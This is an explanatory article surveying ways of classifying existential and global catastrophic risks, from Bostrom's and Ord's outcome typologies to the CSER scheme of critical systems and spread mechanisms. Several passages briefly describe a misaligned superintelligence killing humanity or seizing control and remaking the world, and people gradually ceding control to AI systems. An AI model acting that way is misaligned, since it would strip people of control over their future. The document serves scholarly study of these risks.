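# Outcomes and processes: two ways of classifying existential and global catastrophic risks

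## Outcomes, triggering events and processes: what is being classified

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of catastrophic harm on a global scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity, which today would mean more than 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited possible causes of either include asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. The field of existential risk studies took shape in the early 2000s. Its researchers classify catastrophes either by the state in which the world ends up or by the causes and processes that bring it there.

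Neither definition is settled. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, cite thresholds for a global catastrophe ranging from 10% to 25% of the world's population. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of global catastrophic risks* uses 10%, counts serious harm as well as death, and adds that a precise cut-off may be neither possible nor meaningful. For existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk as the threat of that destruction. "Potential" is value-laden,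 and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether existential catastrophe could be defined in more purely descriptive terms.

If global catastrophes are defined by deaths and economic losses, an existential catastrophe need not be a global one. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives the example of a totalitarian regime that never falls, which might come to power with little or no bloodshed or economic damage. Sundaram and Mani, however, treat existential catastrophes as a subset of global catastrophes.

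### Two meanings of "event"

These definitions mostly describe an end state, as Sundaram and Mani point out, and leave open how the world arrived there. The word "event" blurs this because writers in the field use it for both causes and end states. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, use it for a cause when they describe earlier research as tracing a path from "a catastrophic event" to a global loss of life. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), uses it for a cause when it refers to events that could precipitate a global catastrophe, and for an end state when it refers to "extinction events".

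A triggering event is the identifiable occurrence that starts the damage, such as an asteroid impact or a missile launch. An outcome is the lasting state of the world after a catastrophe, such as extinction or collapse without recovery. A nuclear war, however terrible, is therefore a triggering event, and extinction is one of its possible outcomes.

Confusing triggering events with outcomes can make people who agree about probabilities appear to disagree. Two people might agree, to use purely illustrative numbers, that the chance of nuclear war this century is 10% and that such a war would have a 1% chance of ending in extinction. If asked for the probability of a "catastrophic nuclear event", one might answer 10%, meaning the war, and the other 0.1%, meaning extinction caused by the war.

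The process consists of the causal steps and standing conditions that produce an outcome, both before and after any triggering event. A pathway is one particular chain of steps from an origin to an outcome. The process includes what happened before the trigger because a missing safeguard can matter as much as the triggering event. Some processes have no trigger at all. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and public policy researcher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, calls some risks "unsexy", among them topsoil erosion, biodiversity loss and freshwater scarcity. These risks build up slowly, with no identifiable starting date, and people's sense of what is normal shifts along with them. This is a good reason for definitions of global catastrophic risk to refer to a possible "event or process", as several do.

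### One asteroid impact, step by step

Avin and colleagues use a major impact to illustrate their classification scheme, and the same example also illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose an object 10 km across is heading for Earth and humanity lacks the technology to deflect it. The object strikes and throws up a cloud of dust, which spreads through the atmosphere around the world and blocks sunlight. If the light stays low for long enough to undermine the global food system in a way that people cannot overcome, harvests fail and mass starvation may follow.

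The chain of events could then lead to any of three outcomes. Survivors might find other sources of food, wait out the dark years and rebuild. They might live on in a collapsed society that never fully recovers, or they might all die. The impact and most of the events that follow it are the same in all three cases.

| Step | Part of the scenario | What kind of scheme labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cannot deflect the object | Standing condition in the process | Process schemes, as a failure of prevention |
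| The object strikes | Triggering event | Lists of causes, as "asteroid impact" |
| Dust spreads around the world | Process | Process schemes, as a spread mechanism |
| Sunlight falls and harvests fail | Process | Process schemes, as damage to a critical system |
| Survivors rebuild, stay in collapse or die out | Outcome | Outcome schemes, as recovery, collapse or extinction |

In the fourth row, a system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit would sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The food system is an obvious example.

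The definitions of catastrophe also apply at different points in this chain. Once the famine has killed a tenth of humanity, a global catastrophe has happened, whatever comes next. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on which outcome the chain ends in, and people living through the famine might have no way to tell.

The extinction of the non-avian dinosaurs is evidence that an impact can set off a chain of this sort. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed them by throwing dust into the stratosphere and shutting down photosynthesis. According to Beard and Torres, the prevailing view until then was that global catastrophes do not occur and that apparent mass extinctions were artefacts of a patchy fossil record. The rediscovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 convinced scientists otherwise. The extinction is weaker evidence about the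 last step for humans because, unlike dinosaurs, humans store food.

### Many pathways, many outcomes

The Alvarez hypothesis helped spur research on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight as the asteroid's dust did. Nuclear war and an asteroid impact are very different triggering events, but they could cause harm through the same process. Avin and colleagues group both with volcanic super-eruptions because all three could reduce incoming sunlight, disrupt food supplies and lead to mass starvation.

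One outcome can have many pathways. Some share intermediate steps, such as a loss of sunlight, while others share only the outcome, as with a pandemic that spreads through air travel. Some pathways are also slow and indirect, and Liu, Lauta and Maas's main criticism in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* is that the field overlooks these by focusing on sudden, explosive disasters.

One trigger can also have many outcomes. A crop failure confined to one region falls far short of a global catastrophe, but the same failure could lead to one if several exporting regions fail together. We therefore can't infer the outcome from the trigger alone, or the trigger from an outcome such as human extinction.

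How a risk is classified can affect what people do about it. Asteroid deflection removes one trigger, while a way of producing food without photosynthesis would help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. That shared benefit is hard to notice when the three events are listed separately. Avin and colleagues caution that an intervention that helps against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk still matter.

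### Classifying by cause and classifying by consequence

The philosopher Émile Torres named the two older ways of classifying existential risks in a paper published online in 2018 and in print in 2019. The etiological approach classifies risks by their proximate causes, and takes its name from etiology, the study of the causes of disease. The outcome approach classifies them by their consequences, and its best-known examples are Bostrom's typologies.

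For its purposes, *Facing disaster* (Torres, 2018) classifies risks by neither trigger nor outcome. It instead proposes three "Great Challenges": environmental degradation, the spread of unprecedented destructive power through dual-use technologies (those that can both benefit and harm), and algorithms that surpass human intelligence in every domain but have misaligned values. The first two are conditions that develop over decades and make many different disasters more likely. They are neither triggers nor outcomes, which suggests that those two categories leave something out.

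Classifying risks by cause leaves out most of the process, because a list of causes typically names only one link in each chain of events. "Asteroid impact" is the right label whether or not anyone tried to deflect the object, and whether the survivors had six months of food or six years. Sundaram and Mani put "cause- and process-focused" classifications under a single heading, which is understandable because both deal with how an outcome comes about.

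A single label can also cover processes that start in very different ways. Avin and colleagues concede this about their own table of scenarios, where "natural pandemic" is one entry. Preventing a pandemic that emerges because governments underinvested in veterinary surveillance is a different problem from preventing one that escapes from a research laboratory, because more spending on animal health would not stop a laboratory escape.

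Classifying a risk by its cause also requires choosing which cause to use. When someone starves in a nuclear winter, the proximate cause of death is hunger, but the earlier causes include the soot, the fires, the war and whatever crisis started the war. Lists of risks use "nuclear war", which is somewhere in the middle of this chain. Torres's paper refers to proximate causes and the later history refers to primary ones, and the two may differ. The choice is a convention, usually a sensible one, and the causal chain doesn't determine it.

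People who use the etiological approach do trace causal chains, and Avin and colleagues call such work fruitful. The approach gives researchers a clear programme of finding triggers, working out how each leads to disaster, and removing the trigger or breaking the route. But Beard and Torres point out that this programme works only if a small number of pathways lead to the disaster and researchers can model them simply enough to engineer a solution. An asteroid impact comes close to meeting both conditions, whereas an economic and political breakdown with a dozen interacting causes does not.

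### How the field moved from hazards towards processes

Beard and Torres trace the etiological habit to scientists who, after 1945, became alarmed by their own disciplines. These scientists typically began with a hazard, the event or process that is the proximate source of harm, and followed its effects to catastrophe, for example from nuclear conflict through firestorms and soot in the stratosphere to famine. Many of them were campaigning as well as analysing, and this affected which remedies they favoured. They tended to oppose civil defence, famine relief and other measures to reduce the harm, partly because they had good reason to doubt that such measures would work and partly because they feared that the measures would weaken the case for removing the hazard itself. That position is natural for someone who considers only the hazard.

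Bostrom's 2002 paper, which Beard and Torres take as the start of the unified field, shifted the focus from particular threats to the loss they could all cause. It defined existential risk by the loss of humanity's potential and sorted the risks by outcome. Yet when researchers in this first wave asked how to prevent such losses, they largely returned to grouping risks by cause. For example, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, has one section on risks from nature, one on unintended consequences and one on hostile acts. Much of the literature still defines existential risk by outcome but organises its work on prevention by cause.

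A second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and brought money and new research centres. Some of its members looked beyond particular triggers to "broad" strategies such as better education or political systems. Its quantitative work remained simpler. Beard and Torres describe, among other methods, toy models that assume a single causal pathway, or a fixed distribution of damage, for each type of event.

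The third wave paid closer attention to processes. In 2014 Seth Baum, a risk scholar, and Itsuki Handoh, an earth system modeller, proposed studying the risk that humanity crosses a large and damaging threshold in the systems it depends on, whatever the cause. Later researchers borrowed two concepts from disaster studies, vulnerability (how susceptible a system is to damage from a given hazard) and exposure (the people and systems that a hazard can reach). *Democratising Risk*, a critique of what it calls the historically dominant "Techno-Utopian Approach", raises the further difficulty of comparing risks that differ in plausibility and in how much evidence supports them. Lists by cause make this difficulty easy to overlook because they group asteroid impacts, which are known from craters, with self-replicating nanobots, which nobody has built.

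Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so they describe the earlier waves as participants in the debate. They note that many scholars have moved between waves without feeling that they had changed their minds much, and they do not claim that each wave replaced the last. They also acknowledge that definitions became less precise as attention shifted to complex systems, and that many researchers now refer to "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse" without saying exactly what would count as either.

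## Classification by outcome: extinction, collapse and lasting loss of potential

To apply an outcome scheme, a researcher needs to know what final state a catastrophe leads to and whether that state is permanent. The researcher then assigns the catastrophe to a class, such as extinction or unrecovered collapse, regardless of its cause.

### Bostrom's 2002 grid and classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and probability. Leaving probability aside, he divided scope into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal, which gives a grid of six categories.

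A harm is terminal if it kills people or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they want. A lifetime in prison is a personal terminal harm, and genocide is a local one. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A risk is existential if it is both global and terminal.

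*Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that this grid excludes genocide from existential risk by definition and puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a less serious category. Bostrom's paper partly answers this objection, since he writes that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable, and that a risk humanity as a whole could endure may be terminal for a persecuted group. But recovery in the grid still means recovery of the species, and someone whose people did not survive could reasonably reject that standard.

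Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Most of the definitions refer to posthumanity, his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

A bang is the relatively sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, through an accident or a deliberate act. A terrorist might cause one by releasing an engineered virus. In a crunch, humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. This could happen if civilisation collapsed after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, and the survivors could not rebuild without them.

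In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In Bostrom's example, a human mind copied onto a computer makes itself superhumanly intelligent, stops anyone else from doing the same and remakes the world to suit its own preferences. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. For instance, competition to colonise space might favour colonists who spend all their resources on further colonisation.

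These definitions depend on both the end state and how quickly it is reached. Bostrom classes the destruction of a future civilisation by hostile aliens as a whimper because conquering a civilisation spread over vast distances would take a long time, even though it ends in extinction, as a bang does. Slow extinction before posthumanity fits none of the four classes. It is too gradual for a bang, a crunch requires human life to continue, and shrieks and whimpers require posthumanity. Bostrom mentioned a gradual loss of human fertility but left it off his list of bangs because it seemed too unlikely, not because it was too slow.

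Bostrom's classification by outcome also refers to causes. His definition of a bang mentions accidents and deliberate acts, although his list of bangs includes natural diseases and asteroids. Within each class he lists scenarios by cause, and some causes appear in more than one class. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could produce a bang by killing everyone or a shriek by taking over and pursuing faulty goals. In a footnote, he asks whether a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely could be a whimper, but the footnote is in the section on crunches, and the scenario fits the definition of a crunch much better.

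### The 2013 replacement

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013), Bostrom replaced the four classes with four new ones. These depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning that its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so our descendants would count even if they were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

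The first class is human extinction before technological maturity. The speed of extinction no longer matters, so the class includes extinction from a slow decline in fertility as well as from an engineered virus.

Permanent stagnation means humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse without recovering, or it might plateau, for example because a stable world government blocks new technology. Bostrom also includes recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps rebuilding and collapsing until humanity dies out.

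In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can later correct this. The flaw may be present from the start. For example, if machines without conscious experience replaced humans, the future could be rich and capable but have nobody to enjoy it. Alternatively, the future might begin well but be bound to degenerate, perhaps because humanity has split into competing factions that can never reunite. Bostrom calls this second case ephemeral realisation.

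In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but something later destroys those prospects, such as an attack by aliens. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. He thinks people today can do little about it except give their descendants a good start. He counts it as a success if humanity fulfils much of its potential and then dies out because the universe can no longer support life.

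The new classes solve the problem of speed, but they still depend on more than the final state. A universe with no humans and no successors could result from human extinction, ephemeral realisation or subsequent ruination. To choose between them, we need to know whether humanity had reached maturity and whether its decline was inevitable from that point. This is why Bostrom's two main examples of whimpers fall into different classes. A wasteful race to colonise space counts as ephemeral realisation, while conquest by aliens counts as subsequent ruination.

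### Separating space from time

Bostrom also revised the grid of scope and severity. Scope now ranges from personal through local, global and trans-generational (affecting many generations) to pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

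Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, criticises the 2008 version of Bostrom's grid, an intermediate one that had a "transgenerational" level above "global". The personal, local and global levels describe how widely a harm spreads, whereas the transgenerational level describes how long it lasts, and the two can vary separately. For example, someone with a survivable mutation in their sperm or egg cells may pass it on to all their descendants, but the grid has no place for a personal harm that lasts for generations. Ageing is also hard to place, because it kills every individual without ending the species. Torres suspects that Bostrom added the transgenerational level to deal with this. The 2013 grid still puts space and time on one axis, so the objection applies to it too.

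Torres's alternative records spatial scope, duration and intensity separately, and uses "terminal" only in its ordinary sense of ending something. Under this scheme, ageing is global, terminal and limited to each generation, while a permanent world tyranny is global, endurable and transgenerational.

This classification is clearer, but existential risks now fall into two categories instead of one. Torres would include every harm that is global, terminal and transgenerational, and the worst harms that are global, endurable and transgenerational, because a permanent tyranny could rule out worthwhile future lives as effectively as extinction. We must therefore still judge how bad a survivable catastrophe has to be to count as existential.

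### Ord's three classes

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) simplified the classes by asking what kind of future humanity would be locked into. His classes are extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave the examples of a catastrophe that damages the environment so badly that people remain foragers for ever, unable to rebuild, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and permanently confines people to extremely constrained lives.

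According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Ord also divides dystopias by who wants them. He calls a dystopia undesired if nobody wants it, enforced if only some people want it, and desired if most or all of the people living in it want it. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia. Desired dystopias may be the hardest to recognise, since most of the people in them would deny that anything had gone wrong.

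Ord's classes are easier to explain than Bostrom's because they do not require the idea of technological maturity, but they make some cases less clear. If the world kept today's technology and living standards for ever, Bostrom would class this plateau as permanent stagnation. Under Ord's scheme it could only be a dystopia, since humanity and civilisation would both survive, yet people would be no worse off than they are now. To call it a dystopia, we would have to compare it with the much better future that humanity might have had.

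The table applies the three sets of definitions to five scenarios.

| Final state | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid impact kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Survivors of a collapse remain foragers for ever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A harsh world government stops technological progress for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
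| Machines without consciousness replace humans and build an advanced civilisation | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Extinction, or dystopia if the machines count as humanity's successors |
| Aliens destroy a flourishing interstellar civilisation | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

### Deaths, stakes and recovery

Sorting by outcome separates the number of people a catastrophe kills from the amount of the future it destroys. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also prevent the rest of human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth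 at any one time for another billion years, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives of normal length. By contrast, the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of the world's population.

This argument depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss, which not everyone accepts. It also depends on the surviving 1% recovering. Torres points out that they might not, since survivors under permanent tyranny could have a future as bad as no future at all. In the earlier example of a bloodless but permanent takeover, few people die, but most of the future's value may be lost.

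Classifying by outcome also means that anyone who warns of permanent collapse has to explain why civilisation would not recover. Bostrom expects survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation. He suggests several reasons why they might not: the catastrophe might destroy a resource they need, the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or people might discover a way for tiny groups to cause so much destruction that no civilisation could last once the knowledge existed.

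Recurrent collapse is even harder to explain. Its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy global civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to return each time people rebuilt, even if they had learned from their predecessors' mistakes. The more cycles we imagine, the more likely it is that humanity would at some point leave the cycle by reaching maturity, collapsing permanently or going extinct.

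### When is a loss permanent?

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People living through a disaster could not be certain that it met this definition, because they cannot observe whether its effects are permanent. If a dictatorship took over the world, for example, it might still fall. Under this definition, even a trivial act could be an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across the road would qualify if it led, through an unpredictable chain of events, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but not necessarily wrong.

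She prefers to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Her basic test is whether

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where V is the value of the future, C is the event in question and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The left-hand side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is a large fraction, such as 90% or 50%. An event therefore counts as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as extinction or worse, which assumes that extinction would be extremely bad.

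One of Greaves's examples is a world dictatorship that people have only about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover and that extinction has a value of 0. If the future is worth 1 under a permanent dictatorship and 100 after a successful revolt, its expected value falls to about 2, a loss of 98%. The takeover therefore passes even the stricter test. But if "potential" meant the value of the best future that is still possible, humanity's potential would still be 100. Greaves concludes that this definition is wrong, and that on the best one, losing potential is equivalent to losing expected value.

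The basic test can classify a discovery as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship is impossible to overthrow, but people learn this only years after it takes power. Their estimate of the future's value then falls sharply, so the discovery meets the test. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe. She therefore replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with counterfactual imaging, which measures what an event would bring about, not what we could infer from learning of it. The discovery no longer counts, because it does not make the dictatorship permanent. An alternative is to use objective chances instead of probabilities based on evidence, but then we would have to decide which level of scientific description those chances belong to.

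These definitions allow people to call something an existential catastrophe at the time it happens. However, the label then describes humanity's prospects, and the final state might turn out differently. If people did overthrow the dictatorship against the odds, Greaves suggests, we could still call the original event an existential catastrophe and call the overthrow an "existential eucatastrophe", meaning an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

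In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) says that requiring permanence is too strict. A catastrophe that crippled civilisation for a billion years would not qualify if civilisation then recovered. It could qualify under Greaves's test, which measures the size of the loss and does not require it to be permanent. But the test would also include brief horrors if they were large enough. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. She regards the case as unrealistic and suggests that people who want to exclude it could add a requirement that the loss be permanent.

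### Whose idea of potential?

Torres's more basic objection is that no facts could settle what humanity's "potential" is. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome human limitations, might say we fulfil it by becoming posthuman. An anarcho-primitivist might say we fulfil it by going back to hunting and gathering, and so could see Ord's permanent foragers as a success.

Defining existential risk as the extinction of *Homo sapiens* avoids the word "potential", but it includes some outcomes that most of us would not call catastrophes. In Torres's example, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, and *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it also covers our descendants.

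Bad extinction is a harder problem for Bostrom's definition. Suppose someone copies a religious extremist's mind onto a computer, and the copy multiplies into a population of superintelligent beings. They kill all humans, colonise space and live happily from then on. Torres argues that Bostrom's definition does not count the killing of humanity as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived with its potential intact.

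Bostrom could reply that his 2013 definition refers to the potential for *desirable* development, and that another intelligent species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. If the extremists' civilisation had little value, it would be a flawed realisation. This reply fails if their civilisation is excellent. Some people will then accept that no existential catastrophe has occurred, while others will think the definition leaves out the worst event in history. Greaves leans towards the first view when she argues that, from an impartial standpoint, replacement by another species need not be a catastrophe if the new species has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special.

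Torres tentatively proposes defining existential risk by what happens to the current population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the answers Torres wants in both cases, but it still depends on values, and people may disagree about which future beings deserve concern.

There is no agreement even on how bad extinction would be. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that if it were better not to exist, voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013, he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it was relatively benign according to some ethical theories. His later definition makes extinction easier to classify because we need not first decide whether it is bad. Classifying an outcome as flawed realisation still always requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges.

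The disagreement can affect priorities. A review of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is not in itself good. Someone who holds this view might welcome a peaceful extinction, perhaps through worldwide voluntary sterilisation, but would still regard a permanent dystopia as terrible. The reviewer therefore expects wider agreement about preventing dystopia than about reducing existential risk as a whole.

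Ord replies that we should keep our options open because we are uncertain about ethics, and that later generations could still choose extinction if they became confident it was best. The reviewer answers that survival can close off options too, because humanity might become trapped in a terrible future and lose the ability to end it. The more likely we think such a trap is, the less persuasive Ord's reply becomes.

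*Democratising Risk* recommends separating the ethics of extinction, and of different forms of society, from the analysis of how extinction and global catastrophe might happen. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, limits its discussion of existential risk to scenarios that relate to extinction. Separating ethics from analysis works well for extinction, since people can agree that no humans are left without agreeing on how bad that is, but less well for dystopia, which we cannot identify without deciding what makes a society good or bad.

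### Describing an end state in three parts

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) describes an end state by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Biological survival is whether any members of *Homo sapiens* are still alive. Civilisational capacity covers the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that a viable civilisation needs, which need not resemble today's. Human agency is people's practical ability to influence important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements they live under.

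The corresponding catastrophes are human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. The paper is about AI, and it discusses agency partly because people could gradually hand over control to AI systems. But the same description could apply to a catastrophe with any cause.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not combine the three parts into a single score because the parts describe different aspects of a future and need not share a scale. A large, healthy population might have permanently lost all influence over its future, while the survivors of a catastrophe that killed an extraordinary number of people might still be able to rebuild civilisation and govern themselves. A single score would require deciding how much lost agency is as bad as a given number of deaths. The three losses also need not occur in order, since humanity could die out without a separate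 stage of collapse.

Agency is the least precise of the three. Sienicki and Sienicki represent it with a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and they offer no way to measure it. They also leave open how influence is shared among people. If ten people ruled the world for ever, humans would still control civilisation, but almost everyone alive would be powerless. Ord's category of enforced dystopia describes that situation more directly. A prosperous and contented population with no control over its future would count as disempowered, but might not fit Ord's description of a dystopia.

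A description of the world at one moment also cannot show that a loss is irreversible. Two societies might have lost as many people and as much industry as each other, but only one might have kept the knowledge and coordination needed to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even if a society had not recovered after several centuries, this would not prove that it never could. To show that, a researcher would have to identify what was preventing its recovery.

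## Classification by critical system, spread mechanism and failed prevention

In 2018 Avin and colleagues, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, published a scheme that classifies scenarios starting from the middle of the causal chain, whereas outcome schemes start from the end. A researcher asks which of the systems that humanity depends on would fail, how the failure would spread far enough to threaten most people, and why nobody would prevent or contain it. For the asteroid impact described earlier, the answers are the food system, dust in the atmosphere, and the lack of any way to deflect the object. Other scenarios can have several answers to each question.

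Researchers in a single discipline usually study a single scenario. Astronomers study asteroids, for example, and epidemiologists study pandemics. Avin and colleagues wanted a scheme that would bring this knowledge together, show what different scenarios have in common, and point to risks that nobody has studied.

### Critical systems

The idea of a critical system comes partly from research on planetary boundaries, the limits on how far people can disturb natural systems such as the climate before the Earth becomes dangerously unstable. Avin and colleagues extend the idea from natural systems to everything humanity needs to survive in its current form, including human organs and power grids.

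The classification arranges critical systems in seven groups, from lower to higher: physical, biogeochemical (such as the carbon and water cycles), cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Higher systems rely on lower ones. A person's survival, for instance, depends on working organs, which depend on working cells. The food and health systems, near the top, keep the population at its present size and help people cope with shocks.

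The level at which damage occurs is therefore a rough guide to the outcome. If farming and trade stopped everywhere, billions might starve, but some people could perhaps live by foraging, whereas nobody can survive the failure of their own cells. The guide is only rough because a scenario can damage several levels at once, and because failing to "survive in its current form" can mean either extinction or the collapse of an industrial society.

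Damage can also move between levels. Avin and colleagues give the example of Easter Island where, on their account, people felled so many palms to make canoes that they degraded the island's ecology and eventually its food supply. Many archaeologists dispute that story, so it is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for it. Failures at the top level, such as a long loss of water and electricity or the social unrest that follows, could also do more damage than the original disturbance.

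### How a failure becomes global

Most failures of critical systems stay local. Avin and colleagues therefore treat global spread as a separate dimension and divide the mechanisms of spread into three groups.

The first mechanism is natural spread on a global scale. Some astronomical objects are so massive that they affect the whole planet directly, while air and water can carry dust or toxins from one place to the rest of the world. The second is human networks, such as air travel, the internet and trade. The third is replicators, which make copies of themselves. A replicator may be biological, like a bacterium, digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like an ideology whose followers are expected to convert others.

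These mechanisms are most dangerous in combination. A pathogen that spreads slowly between neighbours can cross the world in a day once it reaches an airport. A worm could help a cyber attack spread faster and further, shutting down health and security systems as well as the mines and power plants that other systems need.

Avin and colleagues also include access to information, which spreads the ability to cause a disaster rather than the disaster itself. If instructions for making a pathogen circulate online, someone might release a home-made one by accident or on purpose, but the pathogen would still need its own way of reaching people. Restricting the instructions would address the spread of the ability, while limiting human contact would address the spread of the pathogen.

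### How prevention fails

The third dimension concerns people. Avin and colleagues take their approach from the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. The framework deals mainly with natural disasters, but it considers many of the human factors that affect how well a society can cope with them.

Prevention can fail at the individual, interpersonal, institutional or supra-institutional level. An individual may lack skill or misjudge a risk. An institution may have too few staff or reward the wrong behaviour. At the supra-institutional level, countries may fail to monitor a danger or enforce rules against it, perhaps because they are in conflict or disagree about who should bear the cost.

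The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 shows how these failures can combine. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting nuclear technology, and people moved between jobs at the regulator and in the industry. Avin and colleagues argue that these arrangements, along with groupthink, gave the regulator too little incentive to be strict. The accident was local, but the same weaknesses could affect the regulation of technologies whose accidents would have global effects.

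They add that the usual responses to disasters, such as compensation and rebuilding, are inadequate when people have little time to react and no second chance. Their scheme therefore gives great weight to failures before the event.

The table applies all three dimensions to four scenarios that Avin and colleagues mention. The last column gives one possible failure for each.

| Scenario | Critical system | Spread mechanism | Failure |
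|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic super-eruption | Food system, through loss of sunlight | Winds carry particles around the world | Nobody has prepared food sources that work in low light |
| Pandemic after a laboratory release | Anatomical systems | A biological replicator travels through transport networks, air and water | The laboratory has too few trained staff |
| Cyber attack | Health, security and utilities | Digital networks, perhaps with a self-copying worm | Operators have not protected essential computers |
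| Virus that infects many species of fish | Ecological systems and food supply | A biological replicator travels on ocean currents | Nobody monitors the disease in wild fish |

### The table of eight scenarios

The table that Avin and colleagues published uses only the first two dimensions, with critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other. It covers eight scenarios, each with its own letter: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised artificial intelligence, and geoengineering termination shock, which is the rapid warming that could follow if people were cooling the planet artificially and suddenly stopped.

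A scenario's letter goes in a cell of the table if the scenario would be likely to undermine that cell's system worldwide through that cell's mechanism. The natural pandemic, *p*, appears in the cell for anatomical systems and biological replicators, and also under human networks and dispersal by air and water. Each cell's colour shows how many letters it contains: grey for none, light pink for one, dark pink for two, and red for three or more. Readers can therefore see where several disasters would do the same kind of damage.

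Avin and colleagues chose familiar, plausible scenarios covering both natural and human causes. Their choice was fairly conventional. *What could go wrong?* (Jehn, 2025), a survey of lists of catastrophes, describes a 2023 study by Sepasspour that identified the eight risks mentioned most often in 31 books and 7 reports. Seven of them correspond closely to the eight scenarios in the table. The eighth is climate change, where Avin and colleagues have termination shock.

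The colours still depend on how people divide up the scenarios. The natural pandemic and the bioengineered pathogen have separate letters, although both would presumably harm human bodies and spread from person to person. They differ in the pathogen's origin, which neither axis of the table records. If we merged them into one "pandemic" entry, some cells would become paler even though the danger had not changed. The colours therefore do not measure risk, though a red cell is a good reason to look more closely at a system.

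### Three disasters and one food problem

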